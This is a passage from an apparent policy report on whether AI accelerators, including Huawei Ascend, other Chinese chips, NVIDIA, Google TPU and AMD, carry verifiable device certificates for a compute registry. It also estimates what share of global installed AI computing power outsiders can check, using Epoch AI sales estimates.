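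## Huawei Ascend and other Chinese accelerators

Huawei's Ascend chips, which it calls neural processing units (NPUs), are the best-known Chinese alternative to NVIDIA's GPUs. Huawei claims that they have a device identity. In a security white paper dated 18 September 2025, Huawei (2025) writes that Ascend NPUs have a built-in hardware root of trust, support secure boot and DICE, and can produce a measurement report containing the NPU's identity.

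If that is right, Ascend NPUs are at least at step 3 of the scale, because DICE starts from a secret unique to each device. They may be at step 4, where the maker certifies the chip's key. But Huawei names no issuer for such a certificate, and no public document explains how to obtain one.

| Product | Highest step with evidence | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910A | 2 | Papers by Huawei researchers, who assume a device key |
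| Ascend 310P, 910B, 910C | Possibly 3 | Huawei's claim about Ascend in general |
| Ascend 950 series | Probably 3, possibly 4 | The same claim, made as Huawei announced these chips |
| Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu and Alibaba accelerators | Unknown | None either way |

### What Huawei claims

Huawei makes the claim about DICE in a passage on startup. The root of trust checks the firmware and generates keys during boot, and is meant to resist chip tampering and malicious code.

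The claim about identity comes in a passage on confidential computing. Ascend's NPU TEE (trusted execution environment) keeps a customer's model and data in memory that the server's main processor can't read. The NPU's root of trust measures the software running on the NPU and generates a report "containing the NPU identity and security status".

Huawei doesn't say that the Ascend NPU signs the report containing its "NPU identity." For its storage servers, Huawei does say that a hardware key signs the measurements and that customers can check the result. The omission for Ascend may be accidental, since an unsigned report would be nearly useless for remote attestation. But the "NPU identity" could also be a serial number in a report that another component signs.

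There is some evidence that an Ascend NPU can hold its own secret. Huawei offers a feature that scrambles a model's weights with secret values, which the NPU generates and stores in its protected area, so that the model runs only on that NPU. These secrets don't help a registry, because the chip creates them during use and customers can replace them. Huawei has no factory record that links them to a particular chip.

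### The same paragraph for two chips

Huawei also makes Arm-based server processors called Kunpeng. Its Kunpeng developer page, *Hardware RoT*, describes their root of trust in almost the same words as the white paper uses for Ascend. Both texts pair the chip with the server's management controller and name the same four pieces of firmware as having passed Common Criteria evaluation, an international scheme in which a laboratory tests a product against its maker's security claims.

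The Kunpeng page also states that Huawei programs a root key and a root public key into the hardware's fuses. The white paper doesn't include an equivalent statement about Ascend.

Huawei may have put the same security block into its Kunpeng and Ascend chips, in which case Ascend probably has a fused key too. Or someone may have adapted the Kunpeng text without checking every detail. Common Criteria certificates normally name the product and version tested, so one naming an Ascend chip would be evidence for shared hardware. It wouldn't show that Huawei certifies each chip's key, because a laboratory can approve boot firmware that has nothing to do with device certificates.

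### Which generations the claims cover

Huawei names no Ascend model when it describes these features. The main candidates are the 910B, the 910C and the 950 series. The 910C combines two processor dies in one package. Huawei announced the 950 series on the date of the white paper and scheduled it for 2026.

Huawei's wording slightly suggests that Ascend chips already on sale have roots of trust. The company writes in the present tense that Ascend NPUs "include" them, but attributes a separate access-control feature to the "next-generation Ascend platform".

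Fewer Ascend chips may support the identity report than have the root of trust. The report is part of the NPU TEE, which relies on an extra component that isolates the NPU's memory and connects the chip to a protected bus. Huawei doesn't say whether this component is in every Ascend chip, only in new ones, or elsewhere in the server. A 910B could therefore have the root of trust but be unable to produce the report.

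Huawei's software supports confidential computing on some Ascend chips, but that doesn't settle whether the chips carry signed device identities. Huawei's *Change Description* for version 25.3.0 of its Kunpeng software kit lists new support for assigning one Ascend 310P, a smaller inference chip, to a confidential virtual machine. Its *Feature Updates* for version 26.0.RC1 lists new support for inference on a single Ascend card inside confidential containers, which are packaged programs that run in such a machine.

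A similar feature on AMD's MI455X was good evidence of a certificate, because the virtual machine inspects the device's certificate chain before sharing memory. In Huawei's method, the Kunpeng processor controls which virtual machine can reach the device, and Huawei presents the method as suitable even for devices that don't support confidential computing. The device doesn't have to authenticate itself, so the 310P could work this way without a key.

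The attestation tools for Kunpeng also attest the virtual machine. Huawei's *Deploying the Remote Attestation SDK* instructs users to calculate the expected measurement from the virtual machine's firmware, a file describing its virtual hardware, the number of virtual processors and a few other settings, none of which could distinguish one NPU from another. Huawei's *Introduction* to the equivalent kit for the newer Kunpeng 950 processor describes attestation of virtual machines and of the platform, and treats device access as a separate feature.

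### Certificates in Huawei's documentation

Huawei's developer documentation for Ascend mentions certificates often enough to mislead someone searching for a device identity. Huawei's *CA Certificates* lists two root certificates that come with an Ascend installation tool, both used to verify software packages. According to Huawei's *Overview* of Ascend Cert, that tool also checks the signatures on software packages, and it updates the list of revoked certificates.

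Huawei's *Configuring Certificates* covers a server program that manages encryption keys for the NPU. An administrator downloads and imports certificates that identify the program to other computers, so that it can open secure network connections. An administrator can install new certificates at any time.

Huawei's cloud business comes closer to what a registry needs. Huawei Cloud runs its servers on QingTian, a system similar to Amazon's Nitro, and customers can create isolated environments, called enclaves, on rented machines. Each enclave can produce a signed document about its software. Huawei Cloud's *Document Signature Verification* explains how to check the signature and provides the root certificate for download. Huawei writes that the certificate authority has several levels, with a separate authority for each deployment of Huawei Cloud and certificates that can change hourly.

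So Huawei can run a certificate authority for attestation and is willing to publish a root certificate. This makes the lack of a root certificate for its NPUs more noticeable, although the enclave certificates do not identify the accelerators in the server.

Huawei Cloud intends to check accelerators. In a section on QingTian's future, Huawei describes a set of roots of trust that would verify each NPU's hardware identity and measurements before the NPU joined a protected cluster. Customers would then attest the whole cluster through those roots of trust. Huawei Cloud would already have decided whether to admit each NPU, and a customer might never receive an individual chip's certificate. Google's TPU service has the same limitation.

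Trusted Computing Group's *Huawei launches open-source Kunpeng Security Libraries project to enable trusted computing* describes software meant to let an administrator check whether a server, a container or a device attached to the server is trustworthy. Huawei had finished the server check, but the device check was in an "early design stage".

It is unknown who, if anyone, issues certificates for Ascend NPUs. Huawei could do it at the factory, as NVIDIA does, or Huawei Cloud could certify only the NPUs in its own data centres, in which case a 910B sold to another company would have no certificate. Nobody outside Huawei has published an Ascend certificate chain. A single one would resolve much of this, since each certificate includes its issuer's name.

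### The Ascend-CC research design

The most detailed public account of attestation on an Ascend chip comes from research. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) proposed a confidential computing design for Ascend NPUs. The team worked at Huawei's research centre in Zurich and at ETH Zurich. Their later paper, *GUARDAIN*, develops the design further and also covers training.

The design addresses a situation with three parties that don't trust one another: the owner of an AI model, the owner of the data and the cloud company that runs the machines. NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor. The Zurich design trusts only the NPU and treats everything else in the server as hostile. It works roughly like this:

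1. The NPU starts with firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and measures it.
2. The NPU's root of trust attests to its state and derives keys for two encrypted channels, one to the model's owner and one to the data's owner.
3. Both owners send their material in encrypted form.
4. The NPU cuts off the host computer's access to the relevant memory.
5. It checks that the list of operations is the one the model's owner intended, so that the host can't slip in an instruction to copy out the data.
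6. It decrypts the material, runs the model and encrypts the results before the host regains access.

Step 2 depends on a signed identity. Without one, a dishonest cloud provider could run a program that imitates an NPU and collect everything the owners send. Dhar and colleagues assume that the maker has fused a key into the chip and that the cloud provider has a public key infrastructure, a system of authorities that issue and check certificates. A registry couldn't simply adopt this arrangement, because the cloud provider may own the chips the registry wants to check.

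Dhar and colleagues built a prototype on the Ascend 910A, the first generation of Huawei's training chip, by modifying its firmware. They measured a slowdown of 0.91 per cent on GPT-neo-125M, a very small language model, and 0.028 per cent on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The implementation section of the 2024 paper doesn't describe fetching and verifying a device certificate, so the prototype tested memory protection and encryption speed but left the device identity as an assumption.

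The team says that the NPU has an on-chip hardware security module and that the design needs no hardware changes. If so, attestation on the 910A chips already on sale depends on their firmware, which Huawei could update, and on their keys. Huawei's researchers presumably know what the factory puts into a 910A, but a design paper can assume a key that the factory doesn't yet install. The results come from the 910A alone, and the paper's account of that chip can't simply be applied to the 910B or 910C.

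Customers can't repeat the experiment easily, because secure boot would reject firmware that Huawei hasn't signed.

### Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu and Alibaba

Cambricon is a Beijing chip designer that sells accelerators to Chinese cloud companies. No known public document describes a device key or certificate in its chips or rules one out. Because it sells to outside buyers, it would have a commercial reason to advertise a signed identity to foreign customers, but its customers are mostly Chinese and it could give them the details privately.

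Hygon's position resembles AMD's because it built its server processors under a licence from AMD. The processors include a similar feature for encrypting virtual machines, with attestation and a certificate chain that leads to a Hygon root. These certificates identify the processors, and there is no public evidence that they extend to Hygon's accelerators, which it calls DCUs.

Baidu's Kunlun chips and those of T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, were first made for their owners' data centres. Like Google and Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba had little reason to publish a root certificate for chips they used themselves. Both have since found outside customers, who might want a certificate to check deliveries.

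Alibaba publishes instructions for attesting an American accelerator. Alibaba Cloud's *构建异构机密计算环境* ("Building a heterogeneous confidential computing environment") describes a rented machine that combines an Intel processor's encrypted virtual machine with a GPU. The driver opens an encrypted channel to the GPU over SPDM, and remote attestation confirms the GPU's state. The page refers to NVLink, so the GPU is NVIDIA's. Alibaba's engineers are evidently familiar with this kind of device identity and could ask T-Head to build one into its chips.

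The 2019 edition of China's national cybersecurity standard for graded protection encourages startup checks based on a root of trust, which is part of the hardware needed for signed device identities. Chinese accelerators are therefore likely to check their firmware (step 2). But the standard concerns whether a machine's own software is intact, and a maker can satisfy it without giving each chip a certificate.

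### Huawei's signature and NVIDIA's signature

If Huawei published a root certificate for Ascend, a verifier could check an NPU the same way it checks an NVIDIA GPU, but a foreign registry would still have good reasons to treat the result differently.

A chip's maker could certify keys that belong to no chip or leave real chips out of its records, as Google could with its TPUs. With NVIDIA, a registry can compare the certificates with other evidence, because a Taiwanese company makes most of the chips, other firms assemble the servers, and buyers in many countries keep their own invoices. Hiding a large number of H100s would require help from several of them. Ascend's supply chain is increasingly inside China, most of its buyers are Chinese, and Huawei itself is one of the largest users, so a registry would have far fewer independent records to check Huawei's list against.

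China has its own cryptographic standards, the SM series, and Huawei advertises faster SM operations on its Kunpeng 950 platform. If Huawei signed Ascend certificates with SM2, the Chinese signature algorithm, a verifier would need software that supports it. This would be only a minor inconvenience, because OpenSSL, the most widely used cryptographic library, already supports SM2.

The political reason is that a foreign registry would have to assume Beijing could order Huawei to certify false keys or to withhold information about revoked ones. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, and its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. An American export-control office can subpoena NVIDIA's records and punish the company for false statements,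 but it has no such power over Huawei, which has been under US trade restrictions since 2019.

Chinese regulators have the same problem with NVIDIA. They can't compel its headquarters to open its certificate records, and they have to assume that the US government can.

Owners outside China might also refuse to register their chips. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Ascend chips could breach American export rules. If a company in Malaysia or the Gulf enrolled its 910Bs in a registry that the US could access, it would be giving the US signed evidence of a possible violation.

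A Huawei certificate would be most useful under an agreement that China had joined. Huawei could hand over its list of device certificates in advance, and inspectors could pick chips at random in a declared data centre and send each one a nonce to sign. This would immediately reveal any sampled chip missing from the list. It wouldn't find undeclared data centres, which would require other evidence such as electricity use or satellite images.

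### The dispute over the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain the risk of "backdoors" in its H20 chip and to submit supporting documents. NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and the chip has a device certificate like other Hopper GPUs. The US government had blocked H20 sales in April and agreed in July to license them again.

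The regulator gave two reasons. American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported AI chips, as in the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced that May. According to the regulator, American AI experts had also said that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

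NVIDIA replied the same day that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, expanded on this in a blog post aimed as much at Washington as at Beijing. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be dangerous because anyone who discovered it, including hackers, could use it. His example was the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. He also rejected the comparison with software for finding or wiping a lost phone, since the phone's owner chooses to use it.

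Despite the denial, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, particularly for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX 6000D, another NVIDIA product for China.

The dispute was about remote access, tracking and shutdown, none of which a device identity provides by itself. The H20's key lets the GPU answer a challenge, but it can't locate the chip or turn it off. NVIDIA's denial is therefore consistent with everything known about the H20's certificate.

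But the Chinese worry has some basis, because an identity makes the other functions easier to build. A location check is of little use unless the verifier knows which chip it is checking, and a remote licensing system would need to know this too. NVIDIA later confirmed that it had built optional location software.

During ordinary attestation, each revocation query sends NVIDIA a certificate's serial number, and the receiving server can see the network address the query came from. A Chinese operator that ran the check regularly would therefore give NVIDIA a rough record of where particular GPUs were in use, even without a backdoor.

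A registry could reduce this problem by having a Chinese institution relay the queries. NVIDIA signs the answers, so the institution couldn't alter them, and the only address NVIDIA would see is the institution's. NVIDIA would still learn which certificates someone had asked about, and Chinese officials would have to decide whether to accept that.

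## How much installed computing power has certificates

At the end of 2025, about 65% of the world's AI computing power was in chips whose certificates outsiders can check, all of them NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. The share rises to about 84% if it includes chips whose makers claim an identity that outsiders can't verify. Only about 42% was in chips that can prove their identity with confidential computing mode off, which is the default.

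We calculated these percentages, mostly from sales figures in *AI Chip Sales*, a public database run by the research institute Epoch AI. Chip makers rarely disclose how many accelerators they sell, so nearly all of the sales figures are estimates.

### H100-equivalents

Epoch converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The figure covers dense operations, so it excludes speedups from skipping zeros. A plain count of chips would give NVIDIA's H20 the same weight as its B300, which does about 17 times as much arithmetic. Epoch chose 8-bit numbers because it understands that AI companies now use them widely, both to run models and to train them.

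| Chip | H100e per chip |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 0.15 |
| Google TPU v5e | 0.20 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.26 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 0.32 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | About 0.35 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 |
| Google TPU v6e (Trillium) | 0.93 |
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | 1 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.32 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 |
| NVIDIA B200 and B300 | 2.5 |

The conversion uses nominal specifications, some of which are uncertain. For example, Huawei publishes no 8-bit figure for the 910C, so Epoch assumes the chip runs 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit speed.

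The measure also leaves out memory. The H200 has much more memory than the H100, which helps when running large models, but each counts as 1. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* listed a new index of inference performance that also covers memory and the links between chips. On that index, capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold when measured in 8-bit operations. Newer chips would therefore probably count for more in a calculation based on inference than they do here.

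### How Epoch estimates sales

Epoch AI estimates how many GPUs NVIDIA has sold from the company's revenue. NVIDIA reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, and the total was $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. According to Epoch's *Methodology*, it divides each quarter's revenue among GPU models, mostly based on what NVIDIA's executives said on earnings calls. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024.

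NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because NVIDIA counts the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. By comparison, Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

Epoch AI's Hopper estimate closely matches NVIDIA's figure, but this supports the estimate less than an independent match would, because Epoch partly fitted the estimate to that figure. Epoch's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the team found a coding error that had made its GPU prices too high. Correcting the error alone would have pushed the Hopper count further above NVIDIA's figure, so the team raised its price assumptions to compensate. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low if NVIDIA's figure is right, and Epoch hasn't fully explained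 the difference.

Google's chips take more steps, because Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has. Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and sells them to Google, reports its revenue from AI semiconductors:

1. In 2025 that revenue was about $20 billion.
2. Broadcom's executives said that custom accelerators made up roughly 65% of it, or about $13 billion.
3. Epoch attributes about $12 billion of this to Google.
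4. It estimates what each TPU generation costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.
5. It divides the spending by the resulting prices, about $4,100 for a v6e and $12,000 for a v7.

The split between generations in step 5 relies heavily on conversations with industry experts. In late January 2026, Epoch revised that split and some of the margins, and its estimate of TPU computing power rose by 36%, while its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5%.

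In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, and Epoch uses that number for the end of 2025, with error bars of perhaps 10%. Before the announcement, Epoch had estimated 2.5 million, mainly from satellite images and statements about two data centres that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch estimates that 200,000 to 1 million of Amazon's older chips were delivered in 2024.

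The estimate for AMD starts from the company's statement that its Instinct GPUs brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. AMD doesn't regularly separate GPU revenue from processor revenue, so the 2025 figures are less certain. For Huawei, Epoch combines analysts' estimates. Published figures for 2025 deliveries of the 910C range from about 300,000 to 653,000, and Epoch settled on about 600,000. The US Commerce Department put all Ascend production that year at only 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely in China.

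Cambricon's annual report gives total sales of 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch subtracts about 7,200 small chips for devices outside data centres, which leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590 accelerators.

Epoch runs most of its models many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median with a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. Most of these ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. NVIDIA's are narrower, running from about 15% below the median to 17% above it in a typical quarter.

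### Why the total went from 15 to 20 million

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at "more than 15 million" H100 equivalents (H100e). The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that release to 8 January 2026. A later edition of the methodology, revised after March 2026, gives a cumulative total of about 20 million. Most of the difference comes from the dates the two figures cover.

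The January figure probably covers deliveries up to about September 2025. A table that Epoch AI generated later in January totals 16.5 million H100e by the end of September, including the upward revision of the TPUs. The 20 million figure runs to the end of December.

One quarter made a large difference because sales were growing so fast. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a graphic on a data visualisation site, gives deliveries by maker for the last quarter of 2025 that total about 4.5 million H100e. Epoch's two big revisions mattered less because they roughly cancelled out. It raised its TPU estimate in January and cut its Trainium2 estimate in March, each by about 0.7 million H100e.

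### The calculation

The share of computing power that a certificate-based registry could cover is

coverage = Σ (n × h) over chip families with a certificate ÷ Σ (n × h) over all chip families

where n is the number of chips delivered and h is the H100e per chip.

All rows in the table below are for 31 December 2025. Epoch's January table breaks sales down by chip model, but its last complete quarter for most makers is the one that ended in September. To bring everything to the same date, the calculation:

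1. adds up Epoch's quarterly estimates to September 2025
2. adds Voronoi's totals for the last quarter to NVIDIA, Google and AMD
3. uses Amazon's own figure of 1.4 million for Trainium2 and Epoch's full-year estimates for Huawei and Cambricon
4. divides the last quarter's NVIDIA sales between Hopper and Blackwell as Epoch did for October, when Hopper had about 3%, and divides AMD's as in the previous quarter
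5. assigns all of Google's last-quarter deliveries to the v6e and v7

Voronoi is a secondary source, but its figures agree with Epoch's. Its figure of 132,000 H100e for Huawei equals Epoch's estimate for that quarter, and its Amazon figure matches the corrected Trainium2 count.

| Family | Chips (millions) | H100e (millions) | Highest step with evidence | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
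| NVIDIA Hopper (H100, H200, H800, H20) | 5.99 | 4.72 | 5 | Outsiders can test it |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (B200, B300) | 3.40 | 8.58 | 5 | Outsiders can test it, documented mostly by generation |
| NVIDIA A100 and A800 | 1.02 | 0.32 | 4 in a preview, otherwise 2 | Microsoft's accounts of the A100 |
| Google TPU v6e and v7 | 2.97 | 2.96 | Possibly 4 | Maker's claim about TPUs in general |
| Google TPU v4i to v5p | 3.32 | 0.82 | Unknown | None for these generations |
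| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 2.40 | 1.14 | Unknown | None |
| AMD MI350 series | 0.11 | 0.26 | 3, probably 4 | Maker's claim |
| AMD MI250X to MI325X | 0.81 | 0.99 | Probably 2 | Inference |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.25 | 0.71 | Possibly 3 | Maker's claim about Ascend in general |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.14 | 0.04 | Unknown | None |
| Total | 21.4 | 20.5 | | |

The total of 20.5 million is consistent with Epoch's own figure of about 20 million. The second decimal place lets readers follow the sums, but the estimates are not that precise.

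Outsiders can check the certificates of Hopper and Blackwell chips, which together provide 13.3 million H100e, or 65% of the 20.5 million total. This includes Hoppers whose owners would have to turn on confidential computing mode before the GPU could respond to a check.

Adding the chips whose signed identities are claimed only by their makers (Google's TPU v6e and v7, AMD's MI350 series and Huawei's Ascends) brings the total to 17.2 million H100e, or 84%. Google accounts for 14 of the 19 added percentage points, Huawei for 3.5 and AMD for 1. This is the most generous reading of the makers' statements, because it assumes that Google's remark about Caliptra and TPUs applies to every v6e and v7, and that Huawei certifies the keys in its 910B and 910C.

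Most of the remaining 16% is Amazon's chips, AMD's older GPUs and Google's older TPUs. The A100 accounts for less than 2%, so including it based on Microsoft's accounts would make little difference.

**Chips likely to sign a nonce under present settings.** Only Blackwell, which makes up 42% of installed computing power, has documented support for signing a nonce with confidential computing mode off. Some Hoppers run with the mode on. Each 1% of Hoppers that do would add about a quarter of a percentage point, but nobody has published how many there are.

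The 42% is still an upper limit on the share that would respond to a registry today, because operators don't have to install NVIDIA's attestation software or let a registry's nonce reach the machine. The actual share is probably far lower, but it is unknown because NVIDIA hasn't published the number of GPUs enrolled in its fleet service.

### How much depends on Blackwell

The evidence behind the 65% figure is weakest for Blackwell systems that include NVIDIA's Grace processor, which are missing from NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes. Epoch estimates that most B200s went into GB200 systems, and that the rack with 72 GPUs and 36 Grace processors was "overwhelmingly" the most popular way to buy a Blackwell.

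Most of the Blackwell row therefore depends on NVIDIA's statements about its fleet software. If those statements were wrong for the Grace systems, the share of computing power that outsiders can check would fall towards Hopper's 23%, and almost no chips could respond with the mode off.

The GH200 is a smaller problem for the Hopper row because it has no published checking procedure and Epoch doesn't list it separately. The largest publicly known GH200 installation, the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, has 23,536 of them, about 0.1% of the world total.

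Epoch also treats sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU of the Ada Lovelace generation, as zero, so its model counts L40 revenue as H100 sales. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. At $30,000 per H100, $3 billion in L40 sales would make the model overcount H100s by 100,000, which would inflate the first result by less than half a percentage point.

### Other ways to count

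The next table repeats the calculation with one assumption changed at a time.

| Change | Outsiders can check | Adding makers' claims | Can answer with the mode off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 84% | 42% |
| Count chips instead of operations | 44% | 64% | 16% |
| Add the makers Epoch omits, at 10% of the total | 58% | 76% | 38% |
| Add five million RTX 4090s | 60% | 78% | 39% |
| Use NVIDIA's own counts of Hoppers and Blackwells | 66% | 85% | 46% |
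| Retire every A100 and A800 | 66% | 85% | 42% |
| Retire every chip delivered before 2024 | 65% | 85% | 45% |

Counting chips instead of computing power changes the results more than anything else in the table, because the chips with certificates are fast. Google received about 2.4 million TPU v5e chips, which make up 11% of the accelerators counted here but provide only 2% of the computing power. One Blackwell equals more than twelve v5e chips in H100e.

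The right measure depends on what the registry is for. A government that wants to know where the world's training capacity is should count operations. An inspectorate that has to send people to examine the chips without certificates should count chips, because each one takes about the same effort to enrol. Roughly 12 million accelerators had no certificate that outsiders can check, and 9.4 million had one.

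Epoch omits several makers that it judges together have less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, though it describes its research on most of them as limited. In March 2026, Meta disclosed that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips. Epoch thinks most are older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper, but wrote off $361 million in Gaudi-related inventory in mid-2025. Even if Intel had sold all 250,000, they would have come to about 1% of the total. Microsoft, Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova disclose too little for an estimate. The table assumes the worst case, in which the omitted makers have the full 10% and none of their chips has a certificate.

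Epoch's data also leave out early chips, because they begin in 2022 for NVIDIA, late 2022 for Google, and 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei. The missing chips include V100s, the first A100s and Ascend 910As, and none of them has a certificate that outsiders can check. Counting those still in use would slightly lower the share of computing power with certificates.

Epoch leaves out gaming GPUs, partly because close to 90% of NVIDIA's recent revenue came from data centres. But revenue understates how much arithmetic gaming cards can do. An RTX 4090, which launched at $1,599, has about the same peak 8-bit speed as an A100, which cost $10,000 or more, and about a third of the H100's.

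Most RTX 4090s are used for gaming, and there is no reliable count of those used for AI. Each million of them in AI servers would lower the first result by about one percentage point. Even with five million, the deliberately high guess used in the table, 60% of the computing power would have certificates that outsiders can check. The calculation also overstates what gaming cards contribute, because it ignores their slow connections.

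Epoch doesn't subtract scrapped chips because it thinks newer deliveries outweigh them. It expects accelerators to last three to six years. Retiring everything delivered before 2024 would remove 1.6 million H100e, but about two-thirds of that is Hoppers, so the share with certificates would stay almost the same.

TPUs are the largest uncertain item in these estimates. If Epoch raised its TPU estimate by another 36%, the first result would drop from 65% to 61%. Returning to Epoch's old figure of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips would lower it from 65% to 63%.

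Reducing the estimates for Hopper and Blackwell by 15% and increasing all the others by half lowers the share to 51%. The opposite errors would raise it to about 76%. Both extremes are unlikely, because the estimates for several unrelated makers would all have to be wrong in the same direction.

### Delivered chips and running chips

These figures cover all delivered chips, including some that were still in boxes or waiting for electricity at the end of 2025. This affects Blackwell most, since about a third of its computing power arrived in the last three months of the year. If half of that third was not yet running, and every other chip was, the share of running computing power in chips that can answer with the mode off would be 37%, not 42%.

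Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks computer clusters that appear in company announcements, supercomputer rankings and similar public sources. As of 1 July 2026, it listed 460,904 Hoppers in service, 41,208 A100s and about 120,000 Blackwells. Air Street Press calls Hopper "the installed base" and describes Blackwell as mostly still on order.

That list has about a tenth of the Hoppers in Epoch's estimate, 4% of the A100s and A800s, and less than 4% of the Blackwells, so it can't show the proportions worldwide. The NVIDIA GPUs in service on it total about 0.8 million H100e, while *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Large companies don't announce most of their machines, so a list built from announcements would miss most of what a registry needs to cover.

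### How the share is moving

The share of installed computing power with certificates moves towards the share in new deliveries. NVIDIA supplied 65.5% of the computing power sold in the last quarter of 2025, almost exactly the share of all chips delivered until then that outsiders can check. The installed share will therefore stay near 65% until NVIDIA's share of sales changes.

The third result is rising because NVIDIA now sells almost only GPUs that can sign reports with confidential computing mode off. In late October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that trend held from the end of 2025, chipmakers delivered another 22 million H100e between January and September 2026, and the total passed 42 million. More than half of all AI computing power ever delivered would then have been less than a year old.

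| 30 September 2026, if sales followed the trend | Outsiders can check | Can answer with the mode off |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA keeps 65.5% of sales | 65% | 54% |
| NVIDIA's share of sales falls to 55% | 60% | 49% |

The table assumes that all of NVIDIA's sales in 2026 were Blackwells. In both cases the gap between the two columns shrinks from 23 percentage points to 11 because Hoppers become a smaller part of the total. The first figure would have fallen below half by that date only if NVIDIA's share of sales had dropped to about 36%. Growth may also have been slower than the trend. Epoch AI found signs of a slowdown, though they weren't statistically significant and might reflect a pause between chip generations.

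Even if every A100 and A800 that NVIDIA has sold since 2022 were still in use, they would make up less than 1% of installed computing power in September 2026, so retirements hardly affect the total. They remain a problem for a registry that has to enrol a million of them by hand.

NVIDIA had recorded no revenue from Rubin by the end of July 2026, so Rubin adds almost nothing to these figures yet. It will be counted in the same category as Blackwell, so replacing Blackwell sales with Rubin sales will change neither result unless Rubin's greater speed increases NVIDIA's share of the computing power sold.

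If the checkable share falls, new TPUs are the most likely reason. Epoch estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e, twice the previous quarter's total. On the trend above, that would be about 22% of all the computing power sold that quarter, the same share as at the end of 2025. So far Google seems to be only keeping pace with NVIDIA.

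The same TPUs would raise the second result if Google's claims about Caliptra apply to them. As Google's share of sales grows, outsiders will need Google's permission to check more of the world's computing power.

Amazon released Trainium3 in December 2025 and has not said how many it has. Epoch leaves the chip out for now. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that about 180,000 would be made that year. Even if each were twice as fast as an H100 and Amazon had received them all by December, they would lower the first result by only one percentage point. The effect in 2026 depends on volumes that Amazon hasn't disclosed.

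According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's first chip in its third financial quarter of 2026, along with Google's new TPU 8i. A registry would have to list OpenAI's chip as unknown until OpenAI documents an identity for it. Each time a large customer replaces some of its NVIDIA GPUs with its own chip, outsiders can check less of the installed computing power, unless the new chip's maker publishes its root certificate.

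## Coverage by AI developer and by country

At the end of 2025, outsiders could check the certificates of chips that provided about a quarter of Google's AI computing power. At CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out NVIDIA GPUs, they could check the certificates of nearly all the chips. The worldwide figure was 65%.

The company that uses a chip often doesn't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips from cloud companies. The owner knows where a chip is and can let a registry send it a nonce, while the user decides what the chip computes. A registry that lists owners would show how many GPUs Microsoft has, but not how many of them OpenAI uses.

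### Who owns the chips

Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Figures in the table are in millions of H100e at the end of 2025.

| Owner | Total | NVIDIA | Other chips | Share that outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 1.2 | 3.7 (TPU) | 25% |
| Microsoft | about 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 (AMD) | 90% |
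| Amazon | about 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 (Trainium, Inferentia) | 50% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 (AMD) | 80% |
| Oracle | about 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 (AMD) | 90% |
| CoreWeave | 0.9 | 0.9 | None | Almost all |
| xAI | 0.6 | 0.6 | None | Almost all |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 (Huawei) | 30% |

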